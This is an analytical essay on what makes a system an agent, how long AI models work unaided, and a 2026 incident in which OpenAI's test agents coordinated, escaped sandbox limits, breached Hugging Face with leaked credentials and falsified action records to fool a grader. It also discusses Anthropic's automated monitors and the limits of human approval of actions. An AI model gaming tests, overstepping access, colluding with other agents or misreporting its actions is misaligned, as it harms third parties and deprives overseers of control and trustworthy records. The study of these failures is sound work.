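Anthropic's scientists did not supply the finding about the enzymes, but that doesn't mean an agent did. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several tests for telling an agent from a mere mechanism. The tests describe systems as they are, not what later systems will do or how people ought to build them.

Some useful cases to keep in mind are a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room falls below 20 °C, a chess program, a chatbot that answers one question and stops, and the chatbot's underlying language model working in a loop for hours to repair an online shop.

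### The human standard

The strictest test, Margaryan's, requires the four capacities that the psychologist Albert Bandura identified in human beings. According to Bandura, in *Agency*, people form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out. They set goals and guide themselves by the results they expect, which he calls forethought. They also regulate their own conduct and examine how well they are functioning. Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, added that people are motivated by their present expectation of a future state, since the state itself does not exist yet and cannot motivate them.

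A student revising for an exam does all of this. She plans a fortnight's work because she expects the exam to be hard, makes up for an evening she missed, and wonders whether rereading her notes is helping. A thermostat does none of these things. A chess program looks many moves ahead, which resembles forethought, but it does not evaluate its own way of playing. The model repairing the shop is a harder case, because it may write a plan, run a test, and then write that its first approach was mistaken. Bandura was defining a human capability, so his definition does not settle whether this is self-reflection or only text that resembles it.

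The human standard also excludes much that people ordinarily call action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention philosophers who think that someone who jumps up to dance when she hears music has acted, although she planned nothing. Other philosophers contrast a dog that eats when it is hungry with a person who asks herself why she eats under stress. The dog would fail Bandura's requirement of self-examination, yet few people would deny that it is doing something when it digs under a fence.

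### Predicting a system from its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by considering how someone might predict what a system will do. A chess player could in theory predict a program's next move by tracing the current through its circuits or working through its code, but either would take far too long. She does better to assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, if the stance predicts a system's behaviour well, it is reasonable to describe the system as having goals and beliefs.

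Almost anything could count as an agent by this standard. We can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to limit the stance. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells, and probably no single chemical explanation covers them all. "It wants food" unites these facts, so the description adds something to the chemical explanations. A simple thermostat works by the same mechanism every time, so saying what it wants adds nothing to an explanation of that mechanism.

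Whether a system really has goals is a further question. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an objective fact about her insides, like whether she has a virus. On the second, it depends partly on who is judging, like whether she has style or talent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung takes a position between the two. He holds that a simple goal is an objective pattern in what a system does, but that people need the intentional stance to notice it.

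### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe. Someone could still predict the stone's behaviour by supposing that it wants to stop the water, so the paper argues that observing what a system does is not enough to identify an agent.

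They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and on the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Its chance of getting the cheese is 70 per cent if it heads right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent if it heads left.

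Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after cheese will start heading left. It should also head left if she instead leaves the cheese on the right but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, because heading left is then the best way to end up on the right.

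The experimenter can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. She makes its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The same reasoning applies to a thermostat. In the diagram, the lower row shows what happens in the room, and the upper row shows what governs it.

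```
      RULE       <------- ? -------      EFFECT
 on below 20 °C                     "on" warms the room
        |                                  |
        v                                  v
     SWITCH      ----------------->   TEMPERATURE
```

The test for the arrow with the question mark is whether changing the effect of switching on also changes the rule. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler on the same wires. At 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the machine on. The room cools to 16 degrees, which is still below 20, so the machine stays on. A person who wanted a warm room would soon turn it off, but the thermostat's rule stays the same however cold the room gets, so the arrow is missing and the thermostat is not an agent.

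Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat passes the test if the "system" includes its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. This point matters more for programs that learn from rewards than for the thermostat, which may seem to pass only because its designers are already agents. A trained program usually fails the test because its policy stays fixed after training, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a world that worked differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

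The test's main advantage is that researchers can run it as an experiment, often cheaply if the system is software. The proof that it identifies agents correctly assumes, among other strong assumptions, that the system learns of each change and always responds in the best way, which a slow or confused agent might not do. The test also goes wrong when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error for future work to correct, though a defender of the extended mind might be less troubled by it.

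### More and less of an agent

Dung doubts that any single test can capture agency, and describes it along five dimensions. A system is goal-directed if it seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation, which a pocket calculator does not. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted and, at a higher level, to learn from the world rather than rely on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person in between. A system plans if it has learned to take steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, and Dung thinks a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

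On Dung's account, only a system with no goals at all, such as a robot that moves at random, fails to be an agent. Every other system has a profile of scores on the different dimensions of agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores highly on the other dimensions. Much of the human standard remains in Dung's account, at the upper end of his scale for intentionality.

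Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. A program that recommends share trades has less efficacy than one that carries them out. Goal complexity is lowest when a system pursues a single goal directly, higher when it must break goals into many parts, and highest when it generates its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

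Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated some systems that are now old, so the scores illustrate their method rather than the current state of AI. ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for goal complexity and generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could use software such as a web browser, got 3 for autonomy and efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also got 3 for autonomy, but only 1 for efficacy because it could affect nothing outside the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a model's scores can vary hugely with the tools and setting people give it, which helps explain why "Is Claude an agent?" has no single answer.

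The grades are judgements, and some are odd. A thermostat changes a physical room without human help, so their scheme would seem to give it a 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools. They describe the efficacy grades as initial guidance that needs refinement. A profile also shows the dimensions along which systems differ, but a legislator or judge would still have to decide where to draw a line.

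### Does agency depend on how one looks?

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, an autonomous one can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Under this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that someone has chosen to observe. For example, Samuel's checkers program seems adaptable to someone who watches only its moves, because the way it plays changes, but not to someone who reads its code and sees a fixed learning procedure adjusting some numbers.

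Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this into a general argument. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of the goal. They argue that nobody can establish any of these without first making a choice that the system itself does not dictate:

1. An observer must decide where the system ends. When a person feels her way with a stick, the stick could count as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
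2. She must decide which causes to consider. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own movement, but in less obvious cases the answer depends on which variables she includes. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their test.
3. She must decide what counts as a real goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal behaves as though sending it were its goal, and a stone behaves as though it wanted to roll downhill.
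4. She must decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense and not in another.

They call this set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have not proved it formally. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so it could not be an objective feature of anything. The paper proposes looking instead at how a system processes information.

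This objection goes too far. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once someone has fixed the causal test and drawn the boundary around the thermostat alone, the thermostat fails, and anyone with a cooler can confirm it. The argument rules out only an answer that holds however one draws the boundary and defines a goal. But physicists know exactly how to convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues leave open even how to choose a frame. They suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more.

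The argument still allows for clear cases. In nearly any frame that someone would have a reason to use, a healthy adult is an agent and a stone is not. The choice of frame matters most for systems in between, which include most of the ones people argue about.

### Agency without consciousness

The causal test concerns only how behaviour depends on its effects, so a system need not feel anything to pass it. A firm passes, for example, when it sets its prices to make a profit and changes them when its customers change. Dennett's stance likewise depends on whether talk of goals predicts behaviour, and Floridi and Sanders state that even a moral agent need not have mental states. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that finds its way around a room without having beliefs like a person's.

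Dung gives two reasons for leaving consciousness out of the definition. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency required it, it would be as hard to tell which things are agents as which are conscious. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals, or between machines, that have nothing to do with what they feel.

This is a decision about how to use a word, and it leaves open whether a system could plan, learn and reflect on its reasons as well as a person does without being conscious. Dung allows that consciousness may be necessary for this, and admits that his claim that a system can act for reasons without consciousness is controversial. Many philosophers think that a reason must be the agent's own, and some of them would say that only a conscious being can own one.

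### The four systems compared

The people who devised the tests gave only a few of the verdicts in this table and mostly discussed other examples. The rest come from applying their definitions, and some of those depend on how a particular product works.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot, one answer | Same model, hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | No | No; looks ahead but does not examine itself | No | Disputed; writes plans and corrects them |
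| Intentional stance | Adds nothing to the mechanism | Yes | Yes, over a short exchange | Yes |
| Interactive, autonomous, adaptable | Interactive only | Interactive; adaptable if it learns | Interactive; waits for a request | Plausibly all three, for the product as a whole |
| Dung's dimensions | A minimal goal at most | A goal and perhaps planning; affects only the game | A minimal goal; no autonomy or efficacy | More efficacy and planning; reasons uncertain |
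| Causal test | No | If it recalculates when the rules change | Unclear | If it notices new effects and changes course |
| Graded profile | One simple goal, one task | One harder goal, one task | Many tasks, but acts through people | Many tasks, complex goals, acts through software |
| Choice that could change the verdict | Include the designers | Treat its calculation as a fixed rule | Include the training process | Look only at the model's fixed numbers |

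The causal test can give different verdicts on two programs that play ordinary chess equally well. Suppose a programmer changes the rules so that the player who is checkmated wins. A program that works out its moves from the rules will play quite differently once it has the new ones. A program that learned which moves are good, and now only looks them up, will keep playing to win the old game until someone retrains it.

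A chatbot raises a subtler difficulty. If a user tells it that her stubborn brother will do the opposite of whatever it advises, it might change its advice. One could count this as adapting its policy to a new effect, or as applying the same fixed policy to a different piece of text, since none of the numbers in the model has changed. Abel and colleagues describe this choice about adapting.

An experimenter could test the model that works for hours by altering the shop's software, without telling the model, so that the command for saving a file deletes the file instead. If the model's next commands show that it has found the file missing and is trying another way to save its work, it has responded to a change in what its actions do. If it keeps issuing the same command, it resembles the thermostat with the cooler. She has to run the experiment to find out whether the model meets the definition.

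### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If two people agree on how a system is built and what it would do in any circumstances, but disagree about whether it is an agent, they probably disagree about what "agent" means. For example, two assessments of ChatGPT differ, though neither misses a fact about the chatbot. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 "partial autonomy", because it produces answers on its own once it has a prompt.

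Disputes over what counts as an agent can still be worth having. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a symposium report, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often call systems agents without assuming that they have subjectivity or can bear moral responsibility in any strong sense. Other people may hear the word and assume both, which is one reason to prefer a narrower definition. Van Lier defends one in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, responding to Floridi's later claim that models like ChatGPT are agents without intelligence. He argues that an agent must be something that things can be "up to".

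Other disagreements are partly about definitions and partly about facts. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate strictly within objectives that someone programmed in advance. What counts as "genuine" is a matter of definition, but people can check the claim about objectives. It is true of the thermostat but less clearly true of a language model, which can take on a task that a user describes in ordinary words and that no programmer foresaw. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the task still came from a person.

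Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether an agent must have goals of its own. Among the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, one from 1997 requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while another from 1999 requires only that it meet its "design objectives". Whether a system has its own agenda is a factual question, at least once someone has specified what would count as evidence of one. Choosing steps also overlaps with choosing a purpose. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that solving a problem requires the ability to identify and start on sub-goals, and that this ability makes agency a distinctive source of risk. For example, a model told to make a failing test pass might adopt the sub-goal of deleting the test.

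Experiments could also test part of the dispute over the human standard. A sceptic may say that the plan a model writes at the start of a long task is only the kind of text that usually appears there, and has no influence on what follows. Researchers could delete the plan, or replace it with a different one, and see whether the model's later steps change. If they do, the plan is guiding the work, which is part of what Bandura meant by forethought. The experiment would not show whether the model intends anything by the plan.

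## How far do current systems act on their own?

How long AI systems can work without help is a separate question from whether they stay within their instructions. An agent might follow its instructions for hours or depart from them in the first minute. Researchers can answer both questions by observing current systems.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do unaided, produces the best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a person would need, not the time the model takes. METR first times people with relevant expertise on its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success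 from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take this form:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person three hours and 20 per cent of tasks that take 48 hours. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It is shorter, and matters more to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

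OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025. The latest horizon that METR's tasks can reliably measure is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. This figure refers to how long the tasks would take a person, although Anthropic described it in a June essay as the model working for at least 16 hours.

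METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks cannot measure them well. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest ones, the results don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR then has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a few more successes could change the estimate a lot. Estimates below 16 hours are more stable. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old margins of error.

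All of these tasks involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task, so a 12-hour horizon in programming doesn't mean that a model could do 12 hours of any office job. People also chose every task, so a long horizon shows that a model can select many useful steps in a row, but not that it would choose a purpose of its own.

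### Who directs the research?

AI companies use their own models heavily, so their records show how much direction the models still need. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At the level below, AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

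In August, more than 90 per cent of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution by itself. But the share that Claude led had grown quickly. It was under 1 per cent in February according to Mint, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent in March.

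These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access to its systems and data.

Supervision at this scale also depends largely on software. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened each action before it ran. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 cases to people. A person may therefore supervise a task by setting it and checking the result, without seeing most of the steps.

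The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Faster models will therefore help the company less unless it reviews code faster or reviews less of it. Reviewing less would give the models more autonomy even if the models didn't change.

Outside researchers have found that an AI system can carry out a long project without producing research that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two projects had a similar result. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate.

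### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation drew on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. The three took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report.

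The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of text, called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access, and had turned off some safeguards to test the limits of what its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

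Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks found that it could leave messages in a software service that all the agents shared, and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used this message board.

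The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

The agents divided this work among themselves. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated parts of them. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. When one such experiment apparently ended an agent's run for good, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and the group became more cautious. The causal test is meant to detect this kind of adjustment, although nobody had set up this episode as an experiment.

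On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

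Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained control of a research cluster. Because of an alert about this on 19 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and disclosed their involvement two days later.

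### What the agents were after

The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can read this text, though it may not reveal everything that led to an action. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside what the user had authorised. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Before the investigators had published this reasoning at length, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents were just completing a task and might not even have considered their work cheating. The transcripts count against the second suggestion.

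Some agents did hold back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

They also concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents they looked at that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it as a reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. They judged the main reason to be the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions.

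Wijk and colleagues treat these numbers cautiously. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol classify it, and they had no time to check the results carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

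With either motive, the agents would have attacked the company to pass the test. But looking for a solution is a shortcut to an answer, whereas studying the grader helps only if several later steps succeed. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents were planning further ahead, although many had no clear account of how the attack would help and wrote only that something useful might turn up.

The agents also tried to disguise how they had obtained their flags. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they falsified some part of the record of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' text was almost always about fooling the automatic grader, not people. The falsification is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to escape human control than it first appears, but it would still be a problem for a company that relies on such records to supervise its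 agents.

### A goal or an engineering failure?

The incident can be read as AI systems pursuing a goal further than anyone had authorised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes close to this view when it warns of agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the incident was a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. On that explanation, the system was still pursuing a goal, but the goal came from the people who set the test.

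This reading explains why the agents kept finding new routes. After agents took control of the shared software service in an earlier episode, OpenAI's staff blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route and started a new message board.

The agents' goals are harder to identify. Most of their activity was aimed at getting a passing score, a goal set by the test. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. So some agents pursued goals that no person had given them, although they had picked these up from other agents' messages and the goals mostly served the shared effort to cheat. These agents did more than choose the steps towards a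 given goal, but they did not choose their own purpose, as Harari's knife would.

The incident can also be read as an engineering failure, because people had trained the models to persist, removed safeguards and left gaps in security. OpenAI's technical report provides most of the evidence for this reading. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and the training software rewarded it. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also trains its models to work together using an approved tool, and thinks the habit of working together carried over to settings where it had not provided one.

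OpenAI then gave such models tasks they could not solve, with large computing budgets and no good way to give up. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had software that reads chains of thought for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the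 breach.

OpenAI later tested the effect of the missing safeguards by running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models have. With these in place, attempts to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but it is the best evidence that the setting mattered. It doesn't show that the models lacked goals, since employees also behave better with clear rules and a supervisor. The customer instructions include an order to stay within bounds, which would be pointless for a system that selected none of its own actions.

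The engineering reading and the goal reading can both be true, because training can produce a system that pursues a goal. The first explains why the incident happened with those agents in that month, and the second explains what they did once it began. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People caused the incident unintentionally, and some of them had seen warning signs.

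### What would tell the readings apart

If a few bad training tasks and missing safeguards caused the behaviour, it should stop once OpenAI fixes them, even in tests unlike ExploitGym. If the models have learned more generally to get a passing result by whatever route works, the behaviour should return in new forms after those fixes.

METR has proposed questions for an investigation that could help decide this. According to The Decoder, the investigation would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded all of these questions. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did in far more detail than how training shaped them, and they mostly rely on OpenAI's account of the training.

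In one fairly simple experiment, researchers could tell the agents, truthfully, that the grader checks only the flag. Agents seeking a passing score should then submit their flags and stop, while agents that had adopted the group's aims might continue. In another simple experiment, researchers could give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If agents with impossible tasks then reported this and stopped, the lack of an acceptable way to give up would explain much of what happened in July. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, so it may already have some of this evidence.

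Other incidents show that the problem extends beyond one test or one company. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic found three such breaches during evaluations it had set up wrongly. As in the earlier incident, models acted on real systems after people made mistakes. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly.

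OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Less than a month later, it announced a wider pause, covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) attributes the wider pause to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access during a training run on 20 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) links it instead to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

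The September case is some evidence that the behaviour outlasted the first repairs. It would be stronger evidence of a general tendency if the agent's model had learned nothing from the faulty training tasks, because a model can keep habits it learned from such tasks even after its developers correct them.

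## Can AI be built to remain a tool?

After the July intrusion, OpenAI tried to make its agents behave better. An older proposal, called Tool AI, would avoid agents altogether. Developers would build systems that only supply information or predictions, and people would make every decision and carry it out. Supporters use "AI is a tool" to mean that AI should be built this way, so the agents that companies already sell do not refute the claim. But the proposal is of little use unless engineers can build such systems and enough people would choose them over agents.

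### A machine that only reports

Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which advises donors on charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to find a goal that a superintelligent agent could safely pursue. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from switching on such an agent at more than 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it.

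He wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky compared the instructions for a tool and an agent roughly as follows:

```
TOOL                               AGENT
1. Work out which action would     1. Work out which action would
   best achieve P, given data D       best achieve P, given data D
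2. Report the action, its likely   2. Carry out the action
   effects and the alternatives
```

Karnofsky thought it was wrong to describe a tool AI as wanting anything, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. He also predicted that advanced AI would be a tool by default, because programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all the software he knew.

Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. Once people had checked enough of these recommendations, they could let it collect some data by itself. Each step may be sensible, but a company that keeps taking such steps ends up with an agent.

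Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that same year that the word "report" hides much of the difficulty. Suppose the system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Doctors who cannot work out how the protein will fold have to trust the prediction. Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but then they must define a good explanation. If they score explanations by how well patients do, the system may score best by telling a patient something false that makes her take her medicine. If they score them by how pleased she is, it may flatter her. Either way, the report has become an action that the system selects for its effect on a person.

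This worry applies less to a route planner than to chatbots, which developers train partly on people's approval. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's prediction. A car's stability control acts without the driver's permission, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. He thought people overlook such software because they mostly notice the programs that talk to them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both tools and "oracles", systems that only answer questions, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The essayist Gwern summarises his argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle is easy to confine, and people can check some of its answers quickly, for example by multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a larger one. But an oracle that tries to be right might steer its users towards easy questions, or try to make the world simpler and so easier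 to predict. Its owner could also misuse it. With a tool that searches for plans, a capable enough search will find effective plans that use methods its users would never have allowed, and users can refuse such a plan only if they recognise what is wrong with it.

### Approving every action

In Karnofsky's design, a person decides whether to act on the AI's calculations. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests how much work this could involve. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days.

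```
4.5 days = 108 hours = 388,800 seconds
388,800 seconds / 17,600 actions = one action every 22 seconds
17,600 actions x 30 seconds = 528,000 seconds = 147 hours
```

One person reviewing each action for 30 seconds, without sleeping, would have been 39 hours behind at the end. But five people working eight hours a day could have shared the reviewing, so a company could have afforded it. Ordinary use is much harder to review. Anthropic's automatic monitor made at least a billion decisions in August 2026. At 30 seconds each, people would need over eight million hours to make them, which is a month's full-time work for about 50,000 people.

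Reviewing also slows the work down. If an agent takes 10 seconds to choose a step and a person takes 30 to approve it, making the agent infinitely fast would save only a quarter of the time. People who have approved thousands of harmless commands may also stop reading them carefully. And a command to open a file, read a password or connect to a server can look harmless on its own, so a reviewer who judges each one separately may miss what they do together.

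Software can reduce the work to a manageable amount. Anthropic's monitor blocked only about 21,000 actions in August, and a person could review them all in about 180 hours, at 30 seconds each. But the people in charge would then control only the actions the monitor blocked, and would rely on the monitor for the rest.

These figures don't count against approving a plan, because a person can read a one-page plan in a few minutes and software can stop the agent when it departs from the plan. In July, a plan to exploit the known flaw in the test program would have looked fine, because the agents attacked another company only later. Approving plans therefore helps only if something also detects when agents depart from them.

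Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require anyone to judge its plans. An agent with no internet connection cannot reach another company's servers, whatever it is trying to do. OpenAI intended to impose that limit, but its agents found a way around it. Permissions are therefore only as reliable as the software that enforces them, though engineers can test that software in advance more easily than they can test a reviewer's attention.

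### Why people may choose agents anyway

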